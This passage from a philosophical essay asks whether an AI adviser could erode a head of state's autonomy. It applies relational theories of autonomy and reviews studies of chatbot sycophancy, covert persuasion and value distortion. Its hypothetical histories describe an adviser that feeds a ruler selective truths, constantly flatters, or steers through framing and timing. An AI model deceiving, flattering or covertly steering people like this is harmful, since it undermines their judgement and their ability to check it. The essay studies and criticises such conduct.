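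Buss and Westlund would doubt that such a ruler fails at self-government. Their example is Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. They argue that even if he had been too jealous or too vain to respond to the evidence of her innocence, he would still have been the author of what he did and accountable for it. They are surely right about accountability, since nobody excuses a murderer for being too jealous to listen. But Othello is an awkward example of self-government, because his adviser, Iago, feeds his suspicions and arranges the evidence. When Emilia, Desdemona's attendant, tells Othello that his wife is honest, he dismisses her. He fails the test while Iago is advising him, and passes it only after the murder, when he accepts the truth from Emilia.

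### Does the ruler have to see what matters?

*The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy* (Knutzen 2020) gives the fullest case for including the fourth reason. Knutzen argues that autonomy requires being able to recognise genuine reasons and values, an ability other philosophers call normative competence. Knutzen criticises "formal" accounts, meaning procedural ones such as Frankfurt's and Christman's, for leaving out this requirement.

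One argument is about responsibility. People earn credit or criticism for how they run their lives, and Knutzen thinks this makes sense only if they can see what makes one choice better than another. Someone without that ability is like a blindfolded person throwing darts. When a precocious seven-year-old wants to do something dangerous, an adult has some reason to let her if she understands what is at stake, but much less if she merely has a well-formed personality.

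Another argument compares ignorance of facts with ignorance of values. Mele describes a King George whose staff distort the information he receives, so that he rules against his own deepest commitments. Most people would say that this impairs his autonomy. Knutzen asks why ignorance of values should be any different. A smoker who knows all the medical risks, but has no idea that her health gives her a reason to stop, seems just as ignorant as one who has never heard of the risks. Likewise, a ruler might know every fact about the decree yet be unable to see that silencing the voters is any reason against it.

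Knutzen adds that the source of ignorance makes no difference in itself. King George would be no more autonomous if his information were wrong by accident, although deception may do extra damage when it also puts one person in another's power. On this view, the adviser in B harms the ruler's autonomy no more than a palace library that happened to contain only books about riots. Historical accounts of autonomy would treat the two cases differently.

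The obvious objection is that this makes autonomy depend on having the right values. Democrats could declare that any ruler who turns against elections isn't really autonomous, and the ruler's supporters could say the same about democrats. Knutzen replies that having a capacity is different from using it well. A person who can appreciate the reasons may still ignore or misjudge them, so a ruler can autonomously make a terrible decision. This is a good reply, but someone still has to judge whether a ruler can't appreciate the reasons or just disagrees, and a ruler who dismisses the voters' complaint looks much the same in both cases.

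The ruler's other judgements can help show whether the ruler is unable to see the force of the complaint or is overriding it. If the ruler was indignant when a neighbouring president cancelled an election, or once fought for a fair vote inside the party, then the ruler can see the complaint's force and is overriding it at home. If the ruler has never given such complaints any weight, even as a victim, incapacity is more likely. This test relies on the pattern in the ruler's own judgements, so it requires less agreement about the value of elections than Wolf's talk of the right reasons suggests.

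Christman also worries that if autonomy depends on competence, the state might protect people's choices on a sliding scale, with less protection for those it judges less competent. Knutzen would set a threshold, possibly a low one, and have the state ignore differences above it. The worry is serious for ordinary citizens, because others should usually let them make bad choices about their own lives. It is less serious for a head of state who suspends elections, because that is not a choice about the ruler's own life. Opponents can resist the decree without first showing that the ruler is incompetent.

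### Changing minds by asking questions

An adviser could try to keep the ruler open to reasons instead of steering the ruler. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) proposes this for AI systems generally. Koralus argues against the "nudge", a way of presenting options that steers people without taking any option away. An AI could nudge people in almost every part of life, and differently in each case, so they would have no shared experience to complain about.

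Koralus's alternative is the good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the central questions without trying to persuade them of a view. The underlying idea is "erotetic equilibrium" (from the Greek for questioning). A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would keep it whichever of an appropriate range of questions they considered. If a question moves someone towards that state, the new view is their own, whether the question came from Socrates, a machine or themselves. People don't have to work through every question in advance, but they do have to respond to good ones when they come up.

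In one of Koralus's examples, a hurried customer orders fish and vegetables from a delivery app, and would have made the same choice after long thought. If the app shows a large banner of what is popular, the customer may order something else for fear of missing out, which isn't a reason they would stand by later. The adviser in D does much the same when it brings up elections on days of bad news.

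An adviser built on this model might ask the ruler what would have to happen before elections could resume, how the ruler chose which countries to learn from, and whether the argument would seem as good if the opposition were in power. Those questions lead directly to the four reasons, so the ruler would have a good chance of passing the test if the adviser were the one raising them. A ruler who got used to such questions might also take them better from a minister, but could instead come to enjoy them from the machine and still resent them from colleagues.

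Surviving questions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a fanatic will stick to an answer just as a ruler who has thought everything through will. To tell them apart, one has to see whether the ruler's answer changes when the facts do, for example when the riots stop, or at least ask what the ruler would do if the facts changed.

Questions can steer too. "Have you thought about what happened to the last president who held a vote in a crisis?" is history B rephrased as a question. Koralus concedes that questions can manipulate, and requires the system both to seek the truth and to help the user seek it. Much of the difficulty then lies in choosing the questions. Koralus would draw them from communities of truth-seekers that the user wishes to join, but a ruler might wish to join a community of loyalists.

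Koralus's other design conditions suit citizens better than rulers. They include strong privacy and user control, to stop companies and governments from tampering with a person's thinking. A ruler with this control could switch off the awkward questions, and the same privacy would keep investigators from reading the log.

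## Relations: where does the ruler stand toward the adviser?

A ruler who can switch off the adviser's awkward questions may still be unable to run the country without the adviser. The accounts so far have mostly been about the ruler's mind. Relational accounts also cover the ruler's position, which includes this dependence.

Feminist philosophers developed most of these accounts. Early feminist critics often distrusted the whole idea of autonomy because it seemed to glorify a self-made man who needs nobody. Later writers kept the idea but rejected that ideal of self-sufficiency. They disagree about what role relationships play in autonomy, as Natalie Stoljar explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* (2024). On causal accounts, relationships help or harm the abilities that make people autonomous. For example, Jennifer Nedelsky argues that people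 become autonomous through parents, teachers and friends, not through isolation. On constitutive accounts, standing in certain relations to others is part of what autonomy is.

Suppose two rulers have identical minds. Both think clearly about elections and talk to an AI adviser every day, but one could dismiss it tomorrow, while the other's government would collapse without it. On a causal account, they are equally autonomous as long as the dependence hasn't yet affected how the second ruler thinks. On a constitutive account, the second ruler may already be less autonomous.

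Causal accounts explain how an adviser could improve a ruler's reasoning, as in history A, or weaken it, as in history C. But they add no new test of whether the ruler's convictions are still the ruler's own. We would have to judge that by whatever test of reasoning or reflection we already accept, so the new tests come from constitutive accounts.

### Power over one's own life

Marina Oshana defends the best-known constitutive account. She thinks people are autonomous only if they have actual power over the matters that shape their lives, and thinking well can't guarantee that power. *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (Baumann, 2008) sets out Oshana's conditions. Some are psychological, such as understanding oneself and reasoning critically. Others concern a person's position, such as having an adequate range of options, enough resources, and the means to resist anyone who tries to control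 them. People must also be able to pursue goals that differ from those of the people with influence over them, without risking reprisals serious enough to deter them.

Oshana supports this with cases of people who accept their subjection. A slave may feel no alienation from his situation, and so pass Christman's test, but he can't challenge anyone who directs him against his wishes. Thomas Hill's "Deferential Wife" buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job, and hardly forms any interests of her own. She seems content, but Oshana thinks she lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". Conversely, a newly released prisoner may long to go back to prison, but he is still autonomous while he is free.

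A ruler can dominate millions of people and still be at the mercy of one adviser. On this account, the ruler at first seems to be one of the most autonomous people in the world, because the ruler has money, guards and plenty of options, and nobody in the country can punish the ruler for disagreeing.

The ruler can order somebody to switch the adviser off, but that power means little if the ministries use the same system to pay pensions and move troops, and the officials who once did this work have retired. The adviser doesn't need to threaten anyone, because the chaos that would follow its dismissal is enough to deter the ruler. Read strictly, Oshana's condition about reprisals wouldn't cover this, but her broader requirement of actual power would.

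Checking the adviser requires people who know the subject and get their facts from sources other than the adviser, as well as some desire to check. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research finding that people can scrutinize an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. This problem is worst for the ruler in C, whose adviser always reaches the conclusion the ruler was leaning towards.

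Governing without the adviser also takes skills that the ruler may have stopped practising. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, use "cognitive heteronomy" for willingly deferring to someone or something else instead of forming one's own judgement. But they think delegating a task can itself be an autonomous choice if it is deliberate and uncoerced and frees the person for other things. Following John Danaher, they add that much depends on how important the task is and whether losing the skill affects other parts of life. A ruler loses very little by letting the adviser keep the diary, but one who lets it judge what counts as an emergency will lack that skill when somebody has to decide whether the emergency is over.

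### Dependence on an honest adviser

Dependence can defeat autonomy even in history A, with its balanced evidence and dissenting officials. Suppose that over the three years the ruler closed the national statistics office because the adviser's summaries were quicker and better. The dissenting officials now take their figures from the adviser too, and the ruler checks the adviser's evidence against a database that the adviser maintains. Each step was reasonable, and the advice about elections was scrupulous. But if the adviser had misled the ruler, nobody would have noticed. The ruler was relying on the adviser's good behaviour, much as a slave relies on a kind master's. Philip Pettit condemns this kind of dependence in his theory of non-domination.

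The conviction in A may still be the ruler's own. Oshana's account concerns a person's general condition, not particular convictions, and Stoljar notes that a person can lack autonomy overall while having it about a particular preference. The ruler in this version of A plausibly formed the conviction well but still isn't in charge of their own life as a ruler. The damage will show later, when the decree comes up for renewal and the adviser may be less scrupulous.

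The adviser is more dangerous than other things a head of state can't do without, such as a treasury and an electricity grid, because it shapes the ruler's aims and nothing else can take its place. The grid has no influence on what the ruler wants, and a treasury contains many people, who argue, resign and talk to journalists.

"The Autonomous Life: A Pure Social View" (Michael Garnett, 2014) bases a theory of autonomy on this kind of vulnerability. It holds that people are autonomous to the extent that others would find it difficult to subject them to their wills. Legal protection, self-respect and critical reflection all matter because they make subjection harder. An army makes the ruler hard to coerce, but it doesn't stop anyone from steering the ruler through the adviser. Even C looks risky on this view because, although the adviser there has no target of its own, a minister who noticed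 the pattern could plant a grumble and rely on the adviser to sway the ruler.

The ruler who stopped listening to arguments for elections after a brother's death in a riot is also an awkward case for Garnett's account. This ruler is very difficult for others to subject to their will, and so seems to count as highly autonomous, even though no reason could change the ruler's mind.

### Too little self-trust, and too much

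Paul Benson locates the problem in how people regard themselves. His example is an excitable, imaginative woman who is prone to emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a doctor she trusts, treats her as mentally unstable, and the medical establishment of the day agrees with him. She becomes disoriented and loses her sense of worth. She can still reason, and in fact accepts the diagnosis because respectable science seems to support it. Benson thinks she still lacks autonomy, because she no longer regards herself as competent to answer for what she does.

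An AI adviser could have this effect on a ruler without any contempt. If the adviser in A politely and correctly improves on the ruler's first guess several hundred times, the ruler may stop guessing. Applying Benson's condition would reveal this loss, but checking the adviser's evidence would not.

Flattery has the opposite effect. After three years of agreement, the ruler in C feels entirely competent and worthy, and so meets Benson's condition, which rules out too little self-regard but sets no upper limit. The wording makes the condition even easier to meet, because people must see themselves as able to meet the demands they think others might appropriately make of them. A ruler who has come to believe that hardly anyone is entitled to demand anything can do this without effort.

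Carolyn McLeod holds that autonomy requires justified self-trust, and that self-trust isn't justified when people overestimate their own competence. The ruler in C fails this requirement, because agreement from an adviser that would have agreed with anything is no evidence of good judgement. So does the ruler in B, who has heard only about the riots and thinks that is the whole record. The requirement is hard to apply, since somebody has to find out how competent the ruler really is. It also has a strange result when the adviser is better at the job. A ruler who recognises this and stops trusting their own judgement has made no mistake, but no longer has the self-trust that McLeod requires.

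### Answering for a conviction

The philosopher Andrea Westlund thinks autonomous people hold themselves answerable for the commitments that guide their actions. They feel they owe a reply to a legitimate challenge, though they needn't win the argument or even welcome it.

*Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar* (Westlund 2011) distinguishes expecting oneself to answer objections from being good at answering them. A deeply deferential person may be perfectly able to examine objections and construct replies, but she doesn't expect herself to. She hears a challenge to her commitments as if it were addressed, through her, to the person she defers to. So the ruler's ability to defend the decree for an hour without notes proves little. The ruler's reaction when a minister raises a point the ruler hasn't prepared for would reveal more. If the ruler thinks "I'd better ask the adviser what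 we say to that", the ruler is deeply deferential.

Westlund's account also applies to flattery. She suggests that excessive confidence could undermine autonomy, just as a severe lack of it could, because answering for oneself takes some humility, an openness to finding that one can't defend a commitment. She discusses James Rocha's example of Bigsby, a comic character so sure of his arguments that he can't consider that he might be wrong. In her view, Bigsby is in the grip of his values rather than governing himself. The same could be true of the ruler in C.

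A ruler who suspends elections removes the main way a country can demand an answer. On Westlund's account, this doesn't automatically make the ruler less autonomous, because she requires a disposition to answer challenges, which someone can have without ever facing one. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, therefore classes the view as internalist, meaning that it locates autonomy in the person's mind. Still, how the ruler treats objectors is good evidence of whether the ruler has this disposition. Someone who felt they owed people an answer would probably keep a few critics nearby. In the abstract of the chapter *Answerability*, Stoljar argues against Westlund that answerability may be enough for moral responsibility but isn't enough for autonomy.

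Oshana's and Westlund's accounts differ on what jailing a troublesome editor implies about a ruler's autonomy. On Oshana's account it does no harm to the ruler's power, since it removes one more person who might control the ruler, but on Westlund's it suggests that the ruler has stopped being answerable.

### The ruler on three dimensions

Catriona Mackenzie tries to settle such conflicts by dividing autonomy into three dimensions. Self-determination is having the opportunities to make and carry out important decisions. Self-governance is having the skills to do so. Self-authorisation is regarding oneself as having the authority to do so. Oshana's account belongs with self-determination, the procedural accounts with self-governance, and Westlund's with self-authorisation.

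This scheme helps to describe a ruler who dominates everyone else. The ruler has extraordinary opportunities, apart from those that depend on the adviser, and a strong sense of authority, but may still have weak self-governance. Mackenzie also holds that people can sustain the sense of their own authority only where others recognise it, and the ruler's courtiers aren't free to withhold recognition. Stoljar points out that the scheme leaves open whether someone who does well on one dimension but badly on another is autonomous, which is most of what we need to know about the ruler.

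The six histories say little about the ruler's wider circumstances, so some of the verdicts are conditional.

| History | Could the ruler do without the adviser? | Is the ruler's self-trust justified? | Does the ruler answer to objectors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: balanced evidence | Only if other sources of facts survive | Yes, unless constant correction has eroded it | Yes |
| B: selective truths | Only if other sources of facts survive | No, it is too high | Perhaps |
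| C: constant agreement | Probably, but the ruler won't want to | No, it is too high | Less and less |
| D: framing and timing | Not while the steering goes unnoticed | No | Perhaps, between conversations |
| E: requested firmness | Yes, at the time of the request | Too low before, perhaps too high after | Less and less |
| F: lifelong tutoring | Probably not | Depends on the lessons | Depends on the lessons |

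In E, the ruler is plainly in command when asking for a firmer conviction, so the ruler easily passes Oshana's test at that point. But the ruler asks because they don't trust themselves to stay firm, and they want to become harder to persuade. An objection often begins to change someone's mind by raising a small doubt, and this ruler has arranged not to have such doubts.

F does worse here than on the historical tests. The ruler in F might have had a fine education and still never have governed a day without the tutor. A human tutor would eventually have retired or died, leaving the pupil to manage alone.

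### Monks and soldiers

Christman has long objected to verdicts like these. A monk vows obedience to an abbot, and a soldier enlists knowing that officers will give orders. If both choose freely and understand what they are choosing, it seems presumptuous to say that they aren't autonomous. The word would then apply only to ways of life that the theorist approves of. Liberal theories also use autonomy to decide whose interests and choices count, so an account that excludes the obedient could justify ignoring them.

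Khader adds that such accounts can harm the people they are meant to help. If living under oppressive conditions is enough to make someone non-autonomous, others gain an excuse to override that person's choices. She cites women who veil partly because their income comes from a shrine that depends on their visible purity. If well-meaning outsiders closed the shrine, the women would be poorer. *Islamist Women’s Agency and Relational Autonomy* argues that theories built around self-government, including Oshana's and Westlund's, can't explain the agency that women in Egypt's mosque movement exercise in trying to perfect their moral capacity.

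Oshana can reply that she is judging the monk's situation, not his values. A monk who could leave next month and has somewhere to go keeps much more power over his life than one whose monastery would hunt him down, even if the two are equally devout. Some philosophers add that saying someone lacks autonomy needn't be disrespectful, any more than saying they lack money.

Other relational accounts allow for autonomy within a strict hierarchy. In a symposium by Benson, Christman and colleagues (2011), Benson says that a sense of one's own worth needn't be liberal or egalitarian, so a person can have it in such a hierarchy. Westlund compares two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position, and considers only one autonomous because she is prepared to take up other people's criticisms, even if they never convince her. On this view, a monk who can say why he obeys, and who thinks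 a puzzled brother deserves an explanation, would be autonomous too.

Westlund's reply is most convincing for monks, and it would also cover a ruler who had openly chosen to follow the adviser on some subject and was ready to defend that choice. But in most of the histories, the comparison makes the ruler look more autonomous than he is. The monk knows whom he obeys and on what terms, and the abbot is bound by the same rule. A soldier's obedience also has limits, since armies generally expect soldiers to refuse plainly criminal orders. The ruler in D never chose to defer at all. Even a ruler who did choose would be handing over decisions about other people's lives, whereas the monk gives up control only over his own. Khader's worry about paternalism also has less force here, since the ruler does not belong to an oppressed group whom officials might bully for their own good.

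Baumann suggests asking what a notion of autonomy is for before arguing over cases. There is good reason to count the monk as autonomous if the purpose is to decide whose choices the state should respect. But if the purpose is to find out who is running a government, we need to know whether the ruler is willingly obeying someone else, and it would be odd to adopt a definition that hid this.

### Can an AI be the other party?

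All these accounts were written with human relationships in mind. A husband can belittle his wife and an abbot can give orders, but it isn't clear that software can do either in the relevant sense.

Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that present AI systems aren't moral agents, so they can't literally respect or disrespect anyone. They compare an AI to a clock, which has no duty to tell the time, although people ought to be able to read the time from it and clockmakers have a duty to make that possible. Likewise, an AI adviser's designers and users are responsible for ensuring that it doesn't undermine a ruler's judgement. If this is right, an adviser's praise isn't the kind of recognition that Mackenzie thinks people need, even if it feels like it. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) makes a similar point about AI assistants. Unlike a human assistant, who has their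 own life and standpoint, an AI assistant exists only in relation to the user's. The adviser's agreement may therefore reflect the ruler's own opinion rather than an independent one.

Trust raises the same problem. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports that some philosophers think people can rely on machines but can't properly trust them. It uses "trust" more broadly, and notes that most current research covers trust in a technology's developers as well as in the technology. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) describes a relational approach that treats trust in AI as trust in the relationships AI mediates. On that approach, the ruler has a relationship with whoever makes and maintains the adviser.

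Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, describes a relationship with an AI companion as having three parties, though it seems to have two. The third is the provider, which determines how the AI responds, can change this at any time, and can shut the AI down. Parents have less control over a nanny. They can set her hours and duties, but if they dislike her temperament they have to hire someone else. Lange compares the companion to Christian in *Cyrano de Bergerac*, who woos Roxane with words that Cyrano feeds him. Even if Roxane knew about the arrangement, she couldn't hold Christian accountable for words that weren't his, and she couldn't reach Cyrano by speaking to Christian.

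Lange objects morally to products that encourage people to expect a personal relationship. A policy adviser might not do that, but its provider has the same power. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and made it much more flattering, then withdrew the update within days. A change like that could turn the adviser in A into the adviser in C overnight. A foreign king could bribe a human minister, but he couldn't rewrite the minister's character. The ruler could ask the AI adviser why its manner had changed, but it didn't make the change and couldn't answer for it.

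For Oshana and Garnett, then, the relevant other party may be the company, which acts through the adviser. A ruler could escape the company by running a private copy on government machines, but would then depend on the engineers who maintain it. If nobody controls the adviser, Garnett's account applies only if the AI has something like a will of its own. Oshana's requirement of actual power extends more easily to this case. Joseph Raz imagines a woman alone on a desert island with a wild animal that never stops hunting her. He denies that she is autonomous, because staying alive takes up all her choices. The animal can deprive her of autonomy without having any view about how she should live. A ruler who couldn't govern without the adviser would similarly lack power over the government, whether or not the adviser wanted anything.

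## What studies show about AI and people's values

Evidence can help answer whether an AI adviser could change a ruler's convictions and whether the ruler would notice. Nearly all of it so far comes from ordinary people using chatbots. It is relevant to several conditions that philosophers set for autonomy: awareness of the influence, approval of it afterwards, openness to reasons, and freedom from dependence.

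### Signs of distortion in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from a week in December 2025. They looked for false beliefs about reality, inauthentic value judgements, and actions that don't fit the person's values.

They call a value judgement inauthentic if it isn't true to the person's own values, meaning the deep principles that guide them across many situations. In their example, someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest knows that the forest matters ecologically, but comes under unconscious pressure from an AI to put economic needs first. The person has the facts right, but no longer weighs them in a way that reflects what they care about. The judgement would be just as inauthentic if the AI had pushed someone who values development towards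 conservation.

The researchers could seldom tell someone's deep values from a transcript, so they usually couldn't check whether a judgement fitted those values. They mainly measured the potential for distortion, meaning whether the conversation was of a kind that could lead to it. They compare this to visiting a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and largely shapes how the patient understands the illness. The doctor could override what the patient wants, but a good doctor won't. For value judgements, the sign of this potential was a user handing moral questions over to Claude. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation on a four-level scale. Asking Claude whether one is a good person counted as moderate, and telling it "I only trust your ethical guidance" counted as severe.

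The table shows how often each kind of distortion appeared. The rates for potential come from a summary by Anthropic.

| What might be distorted | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

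These figures are rough. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Rates varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with about 3% of those about law and government and less than 1% of those about software.

The evidence of actual distortion came from what users wrote. In about 50 cases, people sent partners, relatives or romantic interests messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many soon regretted it, and some wrote "It wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret and kept believing them. The study found no distorted value judgements, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because the method could detect one only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation.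 It would miss the ruler in history D, who is content with the new conviction.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received higher approval than average, for all three kinds of distortion. Approval fell below average where there were signs that a person's values or actions had actually been distorted, but those signs often included regret, so the lower ratings are unsurprising. Where people had adopted false beliefs, approval stayed above average. A user's approval is therefore poor evidence that a conversation left their judgement intact, though this doesn't prove that people like being misled, since they may just like getting the verdict they asked for.

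Potential distortion became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers can't say why. They also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training by how likely people are to prefer them. On prompts designed to provoke bad behavior, choosing the highest-scoring answers didn't make Claude much more or less likely to take a decision away from the user. Ordinary training therefore may not remove the problem.

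Sharma and colleagues' definition of an inauthentic judgement is closest to Watson's account of autonomy, because it compares a judgement with the person's deeper values. It is also procedural, since they think people have to discover their values for themselves. They treat regret as evidence, much as Christman treats alienation, and unlike Oshana they don't think deferring to someone is enough to make a person less autonomous. The definition works well for the forest case, where the person still has values from before the conversation. It works less well for the ruler in D after three years, whose deeper values may have changed too, and it is unclear how to apply it in F, where the AI helped form all of the person's deeper values.

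The ratings also measure delegation better than steering. For value judgements, the rating rises as the user hands over more of the judgement to the AI, and subtle influence on someone who keeps their own authority is rated only mild. In the more serious cases, users nearly always asked for the AI's moral verdict. The ruler in D never asks for one, so might get a very low rating. A ruler who talked openly about clinging to power might not appear in the data at all, because an early filter removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent.

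### Agreement, choices and confidence

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether an agreeable chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already lean. About 1,500 participants each faced ten of thirty decision tasks, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger, or judging a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help or after talking with a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot was either typically agreeable or more flattering than usual.

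Even the typical chatbot was sycophantic (too ready to agree and flatter), giving 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up an average of 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than people who decided without help. Across thirty tasks, the gap narrowed significantly in ten and widened significantly in one. With that many tasks and a lenient threshold for significance, the one widening could easily be chance. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people apart. The more flattering version weakened the effect but didn't reverse it.

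Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's information affected people more than its flattery did. Even a chatbot that mostly agrees with someone will mention some objections they may not have thought of. In tasks with a correct answer, people who talked to the chatbot were more accurate.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, found that agreement can also stop people from learning. They told 557 participants that a hidden rule governed sets of three numbers, and showed them 2, 4, 6. Over three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence and received another set from a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". A chatbot told to confirm that guess might offer 8, 10, 12, which can't expose the mistake because it fits both the guess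 and the real rule.

Among participants who saw sets chosen without regard to their guesses, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 8.4% of those who used the confirming chatbot and 5.9% of those who used an ordinary one. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as the deliberately sycophantic versions did.

Batista and Griffiths prove that even a perfect reasoner would be misled in this way. Suppose, as an invented example, that a ruler thinks it equally likely that 70% of elections held in a crisis end in riots and that only 20% do. By Bayes' rule, each riot the ruler hears about multiplies the odds of the 70% figure by 3.5 (70 divided by 20), and each quiet election multiplies them by 0.375 (30 divided by 80). If the true figure is 20%, ten elections chosen at random would typically include two riots, leaving the odds at about 210 to 1 against the 70% figure. But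 if the ruler leans towards 70% and the adviser chooses examples to match, seven of the ten elections will have ended in riots, and the odds will be about 340 to 1 in favour of it.

The ruler's arithmetic is correct in both cases. The mistake is treating examples chosen to fit a hunch as a fair sample. If the ruler had leaned the other way, the same adviser would have made them almost as sure of the opposite. Across many such rulers, each would grow more certain, but their average opinion wouldn't change.

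The two experiments are compatible because the chatbots gave people different kinds of information. In the number puzzle, people could learn only from the examples, and a confirming example can't correct a wrong guess. In the decision tasks, the chatbot also gave reasons, and on average 38% of the considerations it raised went against the participant's leaning. Agreement therefore seems to do the most harm when it adds no new information. The adviser in history C, who repeats the ruler's grumble a little more strongly, is more like the chatbot in the puzzle. Confidence rose in both experiments but accuracy rose in only one, so a ruler's growing confidence doesn't show whether the adviser is helping.

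### Awareness, warnings and time

In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict and repair it (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026). Participants often called the flattering models "objective", "fair" or "honest", according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site.

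People can also fail to notice when AI influences their political opinions. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues asked 2,582 participants to write about social issues while a slanted AI suggested how to continue their sentences. The issues included the death penalty and felons' voting rights, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' opinions moved towards the AI's position, and most of them didn't notice. Neither warning them beforehand nor telling them about the slant afterwards made a difference.

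Telling people afterwards how they were influenced is a rough version of Christman's test of whether someone would still accept a value after learning how they came to hold it. These participants largely kept their new opinions. They may have come across arguments they found convincing, or the influence may also have shaped the judgement they used to assess it, as Frankfurt's critics would suspect.

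In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning made people trust the chatbot slightly less and think it less objective, but it didn't reliably make them less sure that they had been in the right or more willing to make amends.

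The warning may still have helped a little. The results don't rule out that it weakened people's belief that they were in the right by somewhat more than the smallest effect the researchers had set out to detect. People still felt just as understood and cared for with the warning, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through those feelings.

This complicates the verdict that the adviser's agreement in history C was a covert influence, because that verdict assumed the agreement would stop influencing the ruler once the ruler knew about it. People may keep gaining confidence from flattery even after a warning. If the ruler in C would too, the influence isn't covert by Colburn's definition, and the ruler passes the test because flattery would still work on them after a warning.

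Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether such changes last. Fifty-three participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They discussed four acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings, and four with a neutral one. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings after the neutral conversations didn't change significantly.

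The study is small, and the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. The researchers report that further analysis ruled out this drift as the explanation. They also infer that participants were unaware of the manipulation, because participants rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. That inference is weak, since people can know that a friend is trying to persuade them and still like the friend just as much. Participants could also change their rating of one manager's conduct without changing their values. The researchers didn't test whether a good argument would have moved the ratings back, which matters most on a reasons-responsive account.

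### What the public thinks of manipulated people

Philosophers often appeal to what most people would say about cases like Beth's or Plum's, and psychologists have tested such judgements. In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) found that people hold a manipulated person less responsible, especially when the manipulation bypasses that person's mental states. This fits Mele's explanation of why Beth's new values aren't her own, and suggests that the public would excuse a hypnotised ruler more readily than the ruler in B, who reasoned throughout.

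The evidence is mixed on whether people care that a manipulator acted deliberately. *The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect* cites three studies to support the view that a manipulator's presence matters, but it also cites a contrary study by the philosopher Gunnar Björnsson. In that study, an infection reduced people's judgements of free will and responsibility as much as a manipulator did. If that finding holds, the public may decide that an AI adviser has compromised a ruler without knowing whether the AI has intentions.

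People's judgements about who is responsible for a choice may not show whose choice they think it was. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* describes Fischer's suggestion that our reactions to manipulated people may be about their autonomy rather than their responsibility. Fischer thinks people can be responsible without being autonomous.

Niker and colleagues asked people about everyday influences, such as a friend's suggestion or a notification from an app. People thought an influence less improper when it came from a person or institution that shared their worldview, even after the researchers allowed for how familiar the source was. The researchers suggest that people give such sources easier access to their decisions and check their claims less carefully. An adviser that usually agreed with the ruler would gain that access quickly. Voters who shared the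 adviser's outlook might also see nothing wrong with its influence, but their approval would be little evidence of the ruler's autonomy.

### Politicians who consult chatbots

In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used ChatGPT and its French rival Le Chat for a second opinion. He asked them what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. After he was criticized, his spokesperson said he didn't enter sensitive information.

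Earlier that year, *New Scientist* used freedom-of-information law to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Sharma and colleagues also cite an analysis of parliamentary language suggesting that British MPs use chatbots to help write speeches.

None of this shows that a chatbot changed a politician's convictions. Kristersson was describing his own habits, and he couldn't have reported an influence he hadn't noticed. Asking for the opposite view is a sensible precaution, and almost the reverse of what happens in history C. Kyle's records show what he asked, but not what he believed before and after. Writing speeches with AI may matter more than it seems to, since people in the autocomplete experiments changed their opinions while writing.

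### From ordinary users to rulers

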